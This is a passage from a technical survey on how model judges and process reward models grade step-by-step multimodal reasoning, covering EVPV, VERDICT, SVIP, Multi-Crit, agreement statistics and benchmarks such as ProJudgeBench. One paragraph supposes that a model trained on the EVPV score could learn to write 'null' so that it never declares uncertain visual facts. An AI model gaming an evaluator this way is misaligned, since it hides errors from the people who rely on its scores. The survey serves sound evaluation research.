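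Suppose the extractor correctly reads the thermometer as 80 °C with confidence 0.95. Only the first step of solution B declares a visual fact, and the evaluator, which has misjudged the photo, gives each of the three steps a 0.9 probability of being correct. The table shows the result for three possible readings in the first step.

| Declared reading | Support p | Gate α | Score of the solution |
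|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C (correct) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 90 °C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 95 °C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

EVPV does not catch the misreading in solution B. The 10-degree difference is 11% of 90, which is within the tolerance, so the solution gets the same score as a correct one. Any reading between about 70 and 94 °C would pass. A tolerance this wide may suit lengths estimated from a diagram, but it is too wide for a scale with printed marks.

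The reading of 95 °C fails the comparison, so the gate shrinks its reward almost to zero, which is neutral. But the gate shrinks penalties as well. If the evaluator had given step 1 only a 0.1 probability of being correct, the solution would have scored 0.43 without the gate and 0.74 with it. The gate therefore makes the score more accurate when the evaluator rates a step with a visual error as correct, but less accurate when the evaluator already rates that step as wrong.

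### What EVPV improves

Wang, Guan and colleagues tested EVPV on VisualProcessBench, the human-labelled steps described earlier. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. Their trained evaluator scored 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. EVPV also helped judges without such training, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5. Qwen3-VL-235B, which gained the most, had also supplied the extractor's training examples.

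The formulas imply that the gate did not produce these gains. Because α is always positive, it can shrink a reward but never change its sign, and the benchmark counts a step as correct whenever its reward is above zero. Wang, Guan and colleagues also put the extracted facts in the judge's prompt, which must explain the prompted judges' improvement. Results from their own evaluator fit this explanation. Removing the facts lowered its score to 62.1, and shuffling them so that they no longer matched the right objects lowered it more, to 59.8. With the facts but without the image, it scored 54.9, so the facts did not replace the image.

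The gate can matter when choosing the best of several solutions. With eight solutions per question from the multimodal model InternVL2.5-8B, EVPV raised overall accuracy from 32.8% to 41.7%, almost the same as VisualPRM's 41.4%. With the 38-billion-parameter version, it reached 55.2%, compared with VisualPRM's 50.7%. On a part of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image, EVPV scored more than six points below VisualPRM with each of the two smaller versions. Ranking solutions only by the share of steps with positive rewards, which the gate cannot affect, lowered overall accuracy by about one point, so most of the benefit seems to come from the evaluator and its list of facts.

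The list also contains errors. Human graders checked it for 534 questions and found that 82% of the listed facts were true and that the list included 92% of the facts needed. Only 74% of the listed relations, such as "these lines are parallel", were true. Because reliability applies to the whole solution, a single missing fact can lower the reward for every visual step. If a solution declares three facts and the extractor misses one, r falls to about 0.01 and every visual step loses nearly all its reward, including the two with good support. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose a separate reliability score for each step.

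EVPV also relies on the solver to declare the visual facts it uses. The researchers audited 1,780 steps from 415 solutions and judged that 1,305 needed the image. For 77 of these (5.9%), the models had written "null" instead of a visual fact. The rate was 10.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for the 38-billion-parameter one, so larger models seem to follow the instruction to declare visual facts better.

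The audit gives some reassurance that models don't often leave out visual facts through carelessness, but it has two gaps. First, it checked whether a step declared a visual fact, but not whether the step declared the fact it used. A step could truthfully declare "the thermometer is in water" and then use a reading of 90 °C that it never declared. Second, the audited models had not been trained on the EVPV score, so they had not been rewarded for leaving facts out. A model trained to raise its score could learn to write "null" whenever it was unsure.

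### When the evidence is part of the image

Some models reason with pieces of the image as well as sentences. They call a tool that crops and enlarges a region, then continue reasoning from the enlarged view. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to judge these crops for relevance and sufficiency.

To test relevance, the judge sees the question, the crops and the model's answer, and says whether the crops support everything in the answer. To test sufficiency, the judge tries to answer the question from the crops without seeing the model's answer. The crops are sufficient if the judge's answer is correct. A program can check this by comparing the judge's answer with the known one, which is an advantage over asking a judge for an opinion.

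If the question is what the thermometer reads, a crop of the scale would be sufficient, but a crop of the water would not. If the model looked at the scale and answered 90 °C, the crop would still be sufficient but would fail on relevance because it contradicts the answer. The original question about boiling fits these tests poorly because both prompts forbid outside knowledge, so a strict judge could not use the fact that water boils at 100 °C.

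On V\* Bench, which tests models on small details in large images, crops made by the model DeepEyes passed the relevance test in 50% of cases and the sufficiency test in 59%. Crops made by another model, Pixel-Reasoner, passed in 26% and 41%. Liu and colleagues also replaced the crops with the wrong parts of the image while the models were reasoning. This lowered accuracy by less than two points for both models, whereas inserting a mistake into the written reasoning lowered it by 13 points for DeepEyes and 8 for Pixel-Reasoner. The models relied mostly on their written reasoning, so a relevant crop does not show that the model used it.

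On V\* Bench, GPT-4o agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on both relevance and sufficiency. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 for relevance and 0.81 for sufficiency. For sufficiency, it was 0.85 on questions about one object's attributes but 0.66 on questions about objects' relative positions. GPT-4o was stricter than the human graders about relevance, accepting 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's crops compared with their 37%, though both ranked the models in the same order.

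*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) instead examines a model's internal attention. It uses "rationale" to mean the image regions a model attends to when it processes a word, not its written reasoning. For 1,000 images, the study compared these regions with outlines of the things the words describe. The best of the 26 models scored 31.2 out of 100 on average precision, a measure of how well the regions matched, while random attention scored 5.8. Models with better scores also tended to do better on tests of hallucination, with a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models.

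VIGOR does not grade reasoning steps, and attention is only a rough sign of what a model uses. VIGOR also needs the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely share, whereas a judge needs only the image and the text.

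## Can a judge keep logic, facts and grounding apart?

Step 3 of solution A in the thermometer example reaches a false conclusion that follows from the earlier mistakes. Examiners call this an error carried forward. A judge with separate criteria can pass the step on logical coherence, while one that gives each step a single label has to mark it correct or wrong.

### Labelling a carried-forward error

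Some graders mark only the first error and ignore everything after it, as Sun and colleagues did in MM-MATH. Others mark every wrong step, whatever caused it. Jiang and colleagues' rule for unmatched inferences in MME-CoT comes close to this. A grader can also assume that the earlier steps are true and mark only new errors. The prompts in *VERDICT* do this, listing the previous steps under the heading "assumed correct".

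The choice matters more in longer solutions. Suppose the question is how many Fahrenheit degrees below boiling the water is, and the correct answer is 36. Solution C has five steps: (1) the thermometer reads 90 °C; (2) water boils at 100 °C; (3) so the water is 10 Celsius degrees below boiling; (4) one Celsius degree equals 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees; (5) so the water is 18 Fahrenheit degrees below boiling.

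| Solution | Steps before the first error | Steps that are true | Steps with no new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Marking only the first error takes the least work, because the grader can stop reading there, but it gives all three solutions zero. Marking every wrong step shows which statements a reader can trust, so it is sensible when choosing a solution to use. However, solution C loses three marks for one misreading, and a longer calculation would lose more. Marking only new errors finds the single cause, which helps a developer decide what to fix, but it gives solution C 80% even though its final answer is half the correct value. Recording the type of each error, as Ai and colleagues do in ProJudgeBench, recovers some of the information that a single label loses.

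Marking only new errors is also harder for the judge, because it has to fail "water boils at 90 °C" on factual accuracy and then accept the same claim when checking the logic of step 3. A judge that rates the solution as bad overall may fail all of it.

### When criteria conflict

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can follow one criterion when another favours the opposite verdict. The judges compare two whole responses to a question about an image and choose the better one on a single criterion. The benchmark has 299 open-ended prompts, such as requests for captions, and 126 reasoning questions from mathematics, science, coding and puzzles.

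The reasoning questions have five criteria: visual grounding, logical coherence, factuality, exploration of alternatives, and conciseness. Factuality covers both invented visual details and false outside knowledge, while visual grounding mainly rewards a response for using relevant parts of the image. Solution A's first two errors, the misread thermometer and the false boiling point, would therefore both count against factuality, so the benchmark can't show whether a judge distinguishes between them.

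The researchers collected pairs of responses from 11 models without adding conflicts to them, and kept mostly pairs of similar length. For reasoning questions, they kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so a judge could not simply prefer the correct one. They also dropped pairs if three strong judges agreed on the better response overall. Nine PhD students then compared the remaining pairs on one criterion at a time, with three students per pair. Their agreement on reasoning questions was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). In the final selection, the researchers favoured pairs where the students preferred different responses on different criteria.

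In one example, the question is whether a picture contains more green buses than blue school buses. Both responses correctly answer yes. One describes more of the vehicles, so people preferred it on visual grounding. But it also wrongly states that there is no school bus, so they preferred the other response on factuality.

Xiong and colleagues use three metrics:

pluralistic accuracy = response pairs judged correctly on every criterion / all response pairs

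trade-off sensitivity = response pairs where the judge splits at least one conflicting pair of criteria / response pairs with a conflict

conflict matching rate = conflicting pairs of criteria where both verdicts are correct / all conflicting pairs of criteria

Suppose people prefer response 1 on grounding and response 2 on logic and factuality. A judge picks response 1 on grounding and factuality and response 2 on logic. Its factuality verdict is wrong, so the pair does not count towards pluralistic accuracy, but it still counts towards trade-off sensitivity because the judge chose different responses on grounding and logic. The judge matches one of the two conflicts, between grounding and logic, and misses the one between grounding and factuality. Conflict matching is the more useful measure, because a judge that got every verdict backwards would also count as sensitive to the trade-off.

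The table gives results on the reasoning questions, in percent. For the three individual criteria, guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Grounding | Logic | Factuality | Pluralistic accuracy | Trade-off sensitivity | Conflict matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.8 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 53.2 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 82.8 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 67.4 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 84.4 | 55.2 |
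| InternVL3.5-38B | 71.6 | 70.9 | 55.2 | 37.3 | 75.2 | 47.7 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 64.2 | 70.9 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 22.0 | 13.2 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that even the strongest judges struggle, since o4-mini got every criterion right for only 53% of pairs. Much of that low score comes from requiring several correct verdicts at once. Each pair has 3.4 criteria on average, and o4-mini got 81% of individual verdicts right, so it would get every criterion right for about 49% of pairs if its errors were independent.

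By the same reasoning, if a judge's errors are independent, its conflict-matching rate should be roughly the square of its average accuracy. For o4-mini, that square is 65% and the actual rate was 66%, so there is little sign that its preference on one criterion influenced its verdict on another. For UnifiedReward-7B, a small model trained specifically as a judge, the square is 35% but the actual rate was 13%. It chose the same response on every criterion in 78% of the pairs with a conflict, so it seems to have applied one overall preference to all five criteria.

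UnifiedReward-7B may match few conflicts because of how it was trained. It started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which matched 26% of conflicts, and learned from overall judgments. This training raised its accuracy on grounding from 47% to 64% but halved the share of conflicts it matched. R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, also improved on grounding, but its conflict matching stayed about the same.

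The headline rates are limited evidence of how well judges separate logic, facts and grounding. Of the 281 conflicts in the reasoning part, 180 involve conciseness, which a judge can often assess from length, and only 44 are between grounding, logic and factuality. The factuality column is based on just 58 verdicts. However, the test is harder than everyday grading because it excludes pairs on which strong judges agreed. All the judges also date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

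Asking about every criterion in one prompt, rather than in separate prompts, usually lowered conflict matching. GPT-4o fell from 55% to 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52% to 40%, and o4-mini from 66% to 56%. Only GPT-5 improved, from 57% to 62%. In one open-ended example, the prompt asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket. The first response gave one but invented "period attire", while the second gave a range across two decades. With separate prompts, o4-mini correctly preferred the first on completeness and the second on factuality. With a joint prompt, it preferred the first on both, treating the second's wrong format as a factual error.

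The sample prompt for solution A puts all three criteria in one call, so a developer should compare it with three separate calls before relying on it. Letting a small judge reason before answering can also help. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that does so matched 51% of conflicts, compared with 19% for the version that doesn't.

### Labels from running code

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, get separate labels without asking a judge for them. Their method, SVIP, has a model answer a visual question by writing a short program, which calls vision tools to examine the image. The model writes the program one block at a time and tries two alternatives at each point. SVIP then runs the code, labels each block, and has a multimodal model rewrite the block and its result as a reasoning step. Each step gets three labels:

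- Relevance is positive if the block runs without an error.
- Logic is positive if the block passes format checks and test cases for operations such as AND, OR and NOT.
- Attribute is positive if other models confirm the values that the vision tools returned.

Solution A might look like this as a program:

```
reading = read_scale(photo)         # the tool returns 90
boiling_point = 90
answer = reading >= boiling_point   # True
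```

All three lines run, so they pass on relevance. The comparison in line 3 is correct, so it passes on logic even though the answer is wrong. If another model reads 80 from the photo, line 1 fails on attribute. Line 2 would probably pass every check, because it runs, holds a number as expected, and contains no tool result for another model to check. The labels can separate logic from grounding, but none clearly covers outside facts.

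Errors also carry forward in the relevance labels. When one block crashes, the later blocks can't run, so one mistake can produce a series of negative labels.

Gao and colleagues produced 20,000 labelled training steps this way and report 83% similarity between SVIP's labels and human ones. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter evaluator on different combinations of labels. Their own benchmark, SVIP-Test, measures how well an evaluator predicts the three labels, while VLRewardBench, an outside benchmark, measures overall preferences between responses.

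| Labels used in training | SVIP-Test | VLRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| Relevance | 60.3 | 44.9 |
| Logic | 61.8 | 46.5 |
| Attribute | 60.5 | 43.7 |
| Relevance and attribute | 63.4 | 49.6 |
| Relevance and logic | 64.0 | 51.8 |
| Logic and attribute | 64.9 | 52.1 |
| All three | 66.5 | 56.3 |

Logic labels helped most when used alone, and removing them from the full set reduced performance the most. Gao and colleagues suggest that these labels capture the relationships that hold the reasoning together. But the differences between labels are only one to three points, with no margins of error given, and every label contributed.

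In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, the team merged the three labels into one, so that a step counted as correct only if it passed all three. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.8% on SVIP-Test and from 68.0% to 55.2% on VLRewardBench. The second result is more convincing, because SVIP-Test requires labels that the merged version never learned separately. Keeping the labels separate helped little without the team's scoring layer, which has a separate part for each label. With an ordinary scoring layer, the three-label evaluator reached only 67.2% and 55.4%.

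Predicting the labels from the written step is also difficult. Even the full 7-billion-parameter evaluator was right on only 61% of logic labels and 59% of attribute labels, compared with 92% of relevance labels. GPT-4o scored 55%, 57% and 82%.

### Three judges and their disagreement

*VERDICT*, published in August 2026, gives each criterion its own judge and needs no training. As a model solves a question, it writes three candidates for the next step. Three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B then score each candidate from 0 to 1. The visual judge checks the step against the image, the logical judge checks whether it follows, and the contextual judge checks whether it helps to answer the question. No judge is given the others' scores.

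A program adjusts the scores as if the judges were players in a game, each wanting to agree with the others without abandoning its own view. For judge i, with original score ŝᵢ and adjusted score sᵢ, the payoff is:

uᵢ = −(sᵢ − average of the other adjusted scores)² − λᵢ(sᵢ − ŝᵢ)²

The first term penalises disagreement with the other judges, and the second penalises moving away from the original score. The weight λᵢ sets how stubborn the judge is: 1.5 for visual, 1.0 for logical and 0.8 for contextual. Each judge's payoff is highest when its slope is zero, which gives one equation per judge:

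(1 + λᵢ)sᵢ − (sum of the other two adjusted scores) / 2 = λᵢŝᵢ

Suppose the original scores are 0.9 (visual), 0.3 (logical) and 0.9 (contextual). Writing V, L and C for the adjusted scores, the equations are:

2.5V − 0.5L − 0.5C = 1.35

−0.5V + 2L − 0.5C = 0.30

−0.5V − 0.5L + 1.8C = 0.72

The solution gives adjusted scores of about (0.80, 0.54, 0.77). The program accepts a step if the mean of its adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their dispersion, the average distance from that mean, is below 0.1. Here the mean is 0.71 but the dispersion is 0.11, so the program rejects the step.

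| Original scores (V, L, C) | Adjusted scores | Mean, before → after | Dispersion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.700 → 0.700 | 0 | accepted |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.80, 0.54, 0.77 | 0.700 → 0.708 | 0.109 | rejected |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.48, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.700 → 0.660 | 0.120 | rejected |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.58 | 0.700 → 0.733 | 0.1003 | narrowly rejected |

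If several candidates pass, the program keeps the one with the highest mean. If none passes, which happens on about 15% of steps, it keeps the one with the highest mean minus dispersion.

The adjustment in *VERDICT* preserves the mean weighted by λ, which is 0.718 before and after in the worked example. The main text states that it preserves the plain mean, but the table shows that this is wrong. The supplement gives the correct result and reports that the plain mean moved by less than 0.01 in the experiments. However, a strong objection from the visual judge alone would lower the plain mean by 0.04, while the same objection from the contextual judge would raise it by 0.03. The visual judge's objections therefore count for more, as the researchers intended.

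The published prompts separate the criteria less cleanly than the judges' names suggest. The visual judge also considers whether the step makes progress on the question, and the contextual judge considers whether it is physically plausible. None of the judges is asked to check outside facts. The logical judge must lower its score for any fact that the question or earlier steps don't contain. The rubric implies a logical score of about 0.2 for "water boils at 100 °C", and the same score for "water boils at 90 °C". Even if both other judges gave the true statement 0.9, the dispersion would be 0.13 and the program would reject it.

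A similar problem appears in a failure case where the question compares the heights of a notebook and a step stool, but no stool is visible in the image. The base model correctly reasoned that a stool on the floor would be lower than a notebook at table height. With the judges, the solution used only what was visible and reached the wrong answer.

The researchers tested the method on six benchmarks, most of which test spatial or other visual perception, using the same 7-billion-parameter model to write the solutions. The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent. The methods in the last three columns use the same judges but combine the scores differently.

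| Benchmark | No judges | Highest minimum | Highest mean | *VERDICT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 56.1 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| CV-Bench-3D | 76.4 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| CV-Bench-2D | 74.3 | 75.2 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| BLINK | 48.3 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 51.3 |
| MMStar | 61.3 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 65.9 |
| AI2D | 81.5 | 81.1 | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | 66.3 | 66.9 | 68.7 | 70.2 |

Choosing the step with the highest plain mean accounted for 2.4 points of the 3.8-point average gain. The adjustment and the dispersion check added the other 1.4 and required almost no extra computation once the judges had produced their scores. Their advantage over the plain mean was larger with weaker judges on five of the six benchmarks. On BLINK, it was 1.2 points with the 7-billion-parameter judges and 4.6 with 2-billion-parameter ones.

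Disagreement among the judges is a fairly weak sign of error. It scored about 0.65 at separating steps in solutions with wrong answers from steps in solutions with right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 3DSRBench, 48% of the rejected candidates came from solutions that reached the right answer. The three judges are also copies of one model, so they can agree on the same mistake.

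The dispersion of three scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.44, so every dispersion limit above that should accept the same steps. Yet reported accuracy on 3DSRBench drops from around 60% at a limit of 1.0 to 57–58% at higher limits. The cause is unclear, but the drop is nearly as large as the method's gain on that benchmark, so small differences on it are weak evidence.

### Averages, minimums and gates

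Averaging lets a high score on one criterion make up for failure on another. If a judge gives solution B 0 for grounding, 1 for factual accuracy and 1 for logic, its average is 0.67, which is higher than that of a solution scoring 0.6 on all three. Yet the misreading makes solution B useless to someone copying the temperature into a laboratory notebook. Taking the minimum instead would give solution B 0 and the other solution 0.6.

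The minimum nevertheless did worse than the mean on all six benchmarks above, probably because it depends entirely on the lowest of three unreliable scores. If three judges each wrongly fail 10% of good steps, and their errors are independent, the minimum will fail 27% of good steps. This gets worse when a criterion doesn't apply to the step, such as when a fact about boiling points is given a visual score. SVIP's merged label is also a minimum, since one negative label makes the whole step negative, and it did worse than separate labels. Both experiments used small judges or noisy labels, so a minimum may work better with more accurate judges or labels.

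A gate is a compromise that applies a strict test to one criterion and averages the rest. EVPV's gate on visual steps is a soft version. A simpler gate would reject any solution with a failed perception step, then rank the others by their average scores. This makes sense when failing that criterion makes a solution useless and the judge can detect the failure reliably enough. The gate should also ignore steps the criterion doesn't apply to.

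When weak judges rank candidates, averaging the scores is the safer default, preferably with a check for disagreement. The right gate also depends on the user, since a gate on grounding would reject solution B even if the user only needs its correct answer.

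## How closely do model judges agree with human graders?

A judge with 82% accuracy may be only two points better than accepting every step as correct. Suppose people grade 1,000 steps and find 200 wrong. A judge that flags half of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones matches the human grades on 820 steps, while accepting every step would match them on 800.

| | Judge flags the step | Judge passes the step | Total |
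|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, according to people | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct, according to people | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the human graders on 100 + 720 = 820 steps, so its accuracy is 82%. A program that marks every step as correct would get 80%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

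If the judge had placed its 180 flags at random, it would still have agreed with people on about 69% of steps. Both would have called 3.6% of steps wrong (20% × 18%) and 65.6% correct (80% × 82%). Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.42. The program that calls everything correct has a kappa of 0.

A developer also needs the judge's recall and precision, because kappa does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, here 50%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 100 of 180, or 56%, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

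The F1 score combines precision and recall. This judge scores 0.53 on wrong steps and 0.89 on correct steps. The program that calls everything correct also scores 0.89 on correct steps, so the two differ only in their scores on wrong steps. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.71 for the judge and 0.44 for the program.

### Recovering the true error rate

The judge flags 18% of the steps, close to the true error rate of 20%, but only because its 80 false alarms nearly offset the 100 errors it misses. The same judge would flag 26% of the steps if 40% were wrong, and 14% if 10% were wrong. A developer comparing models with these two error rates would see a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 30.

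Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as medical screening. The formula uses recall and specificity, which is the share of correct steps that the judge passes (90% here). Flags come from two sources, errors caught and false alarms:

share flagged = error rate × recall + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

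0.18 = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.1

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

(0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20

Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, but the arithmetic is equivalent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

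The developer has to estimate recall and specificity from a sample that people have also graded, and small mistakes in those estimates can noticeably change the corrected error rate. If the sample put specificity at 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected error rate would be 16% instead of 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When recall and specificity add to 1, the judge flags wrong and correct steps at the same rate, and no formula can recover the error rate from its flags.

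The correction also requires more human labels than one might expect. If people label 200 randomly chosen steps and the judge grades an unlimited number, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 percentage points either way for the example. The 200 human labels alone would give 5.5 points either way. With a judge this weak, a developer who wants a single error rate would do better to use only the human labels. A more accurate judge can reverse this result, and Lee and colleagues work out when it does.

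A method called PPI++ combines the two kinds of grades better in this case. It starts from the human error rate in the labelled sample, then adjusts it by how much the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the full set. In the example, the interval would shrink slightly, to about 5 points either way. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that PPI++ needs human labels for each model under test. With the older formula, developers can reuse the judge's recall and specificity for other models, provided the judge is equally accurate on all of them. All these intervals treat steps as independent, but steps in one solution often share a mistake, so the real uncertainty is larger.

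### ProJudgeBench

In March 2025, Ai and colleagues released ProJudgeBench, a set of 2,400 solutions with 50,118 human-labelled steps. It covers 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, from primary school to olympiad level, some with images and some without. Each problem has six solutions, one from each of five models and a reference solution with every step marked correct.

Six experts with at least undergraduate training marked each step correct or wrong and labeled each wrong one with an error type. They could refer to a worked solution. The model judges had only the correct final answer and were prompted to solve the problem themselves before grading.

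People marked 21.6% of the steps as wrong, so a program that called every step correct would score 78.4%. The table gives results in percent for judges without special training. A judge gets credit for an error type only if it names the type people chose.

| Judge | Steps marked correctly | All error types | Visual interpretation | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 44.9 | 9.6 | 52.9 | 16.1 |
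| InternVL2.5-38B | 78.9 | 17.1 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| *Every step called correct* | 78.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77.9 | 33.9 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 72.6 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 40.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.5 | 35.5 | 26.6 | 40.7 | 12.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 66.7 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.6 | 6.8 | 0 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

Only GPT-4o clearly beat the program. The results do not include its kappa, but the other figures let us estimate a range. GPT-4o must have flagged at least the 44.9% of errors whose type it named correctly. With 85.1% accuracy, its kappa would be about 0.48 if it flagged only those errors and about 0.65 if it flagged every error. Both values indicate moderate agreement and are higher than the kappa of the judge in the worked example.

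The three main error types correspond to visual grounding, logical coherence and factual accuracy. GPT-4o was far better at labeling reasoning errors than visual or factual ones. Its 9.6% score on visual errors probably understates how many it noticed, because it would get no credit for flagging a misread diagram but labeling it a reasoning error. Reasoning errors are also the most common type, so a judge that used this label whenever it was unsure would score well on them.

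The two Gemini judges named almost three times as many visual errors as GPT-4o, even though both did worse overall than the program. Their low accuracy suggests that they also flagged many correct steps. A developer who mainly needs to find misread images might reasonably prefer Gemini, although GPT-4o is more accurate overall.

Poor grading alone probably doesn't explain the smallest judges' low scores. A judge that called every step wrong would score 21.6%, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 11.5%. The prompt requires a list with exactly one entry per step, and small models may often have returned lists that the scoring program could not use.

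Some of the disagreement may also come from steps that build on an earlier mistake. Solutions with errors contain 6.6 wrong steps on average but only one or two types of error, which suggests that human graders often marked these steps wrong too. The judge's prompt has no rule for them, so a judge may pass some that human graders failed.

Accuracy also varied with subject and difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL-72B marked 84% of steps correctly in biology but 77% in physics. Physics solutions contain slightly more errors, which accounts for roughly two points of that gap. Accuracy differed more between difficulty levels. Gemini 2.0's accuracy was 80% on high-school problems and 56% on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, which people also find hardest to grade.

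### Which model judges which

Ai and colleagues also compared accuracy for different pairs of judge and solver. They give exact figures in the text for one pair of models, each grading the other:

| Judge | Model that wrote the solutions | Accuracy on those solutions | Judge's accuracy on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 84.31% | 85.10% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | GPT-4o | 15.69% | 23.26% |

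They conclude that larger models grade smaller ones well, while smaller models struggle to grade larger ones. The second row fits this, since MiniCPM did worse on GPT-4o's solutions than overall. The first row is weaker evidence, because GPT-4o was no more accurate on MiniCPM's solutions than on the rest of the benchmark. The two figures also add up to exactly 100%, which is an odd coincidence for separate measurements, so they may contain a mistake.

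InternVL models graded solutions from their own family more accurately than other solutions. Ai and colleagues attribute this to shared training data and reasoning styles. Reusing one correction for every model assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all models' solutions, but these judges were not. A developer comparing two models should therefore have people label some steps from each.

Ai and colleagues also compared the errors each of two models made when solving problems with the errors it found as a judge. Both models often misread images and rarely caught such misreadings. They also made many calculation errors but were fairly good at finding them. This makes sense, because a judge can redo a calculation from the written text without reading the image again.

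### VisualProcessBench

Judges in VisualProcessBench have to find every wrong step, not just the first. The questions come from five existing benchmarks, most of them about mathematics. Human annotators labeled 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 wrong and 2,674 neutral. Wang and colleagues leave out the neutral steps when scoring, and about 32% of the rest are wrong.

The metric is macro-F1, so a judge that marked every step correct would score only about 41. One that flagged steps at random, at the true error rate, would score 50. Two studies have tested prompted judges on the benchmark, one by Wang and colleagues in 2025 and one by Wang, Guan and colleagues in March 2026.

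| Judge | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 67.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | – | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | – | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | – | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 | – |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.4 | – |

Wang and colleagues read the verdicts of the weaker open models and found that these models usually wrote a positive analysis and passed most steps. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on wrong ones. These scores imply that it flagged about 14% of the wrong steps and 13% of the correct ones. Its flags therefore gave almost no information about which steps were wrong, and the correction formula would not help.

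The best score, 67.1, is still modest. If Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged as many steps as people did, it found about 55% of the wrong steps, 45% of its flags were false alarms, and its kappa was about 0.34. On the same assumption, GPT-4o's kappa was about 0.21, well below the range implied by ProJudgeBench. ProJudgeBench includes solutions from much weaker models, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot, and 400 reference solutions without any errors. GPT-4o also wrote about 30% of the solutions in VisualProcessBench, so it was partly grading its own work.

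The two judges that appear in both studies scored 3.3 and 4.3 points lower in the second one. The models and human labels were nominally the same, so the cause is probably the prompt or some other detail of the setup. A difference of three or four points between judges tested in different studies is therefore weak evidence that one judge is better than the other.

Mistakes in the human labels can't explain most of the gap between 67 and 100. Annotators could skip questions they did not understand, and the researchers reviewed about 10% of the solutions in each batch and sent back batches with errors. They don't report how often two annotators agreed, but even if one label in ten were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still score about 89.

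Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at reading images and solving problems, so the scores in the table are probably lower than a current judge could achieve.

More recent results on this benchmark are for trained evaluators and are hard to compare with those of prompted judges. A process reward model outputs a probability, so its developer has to choose a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the highest F1. A prompted judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no cutoff to tune.

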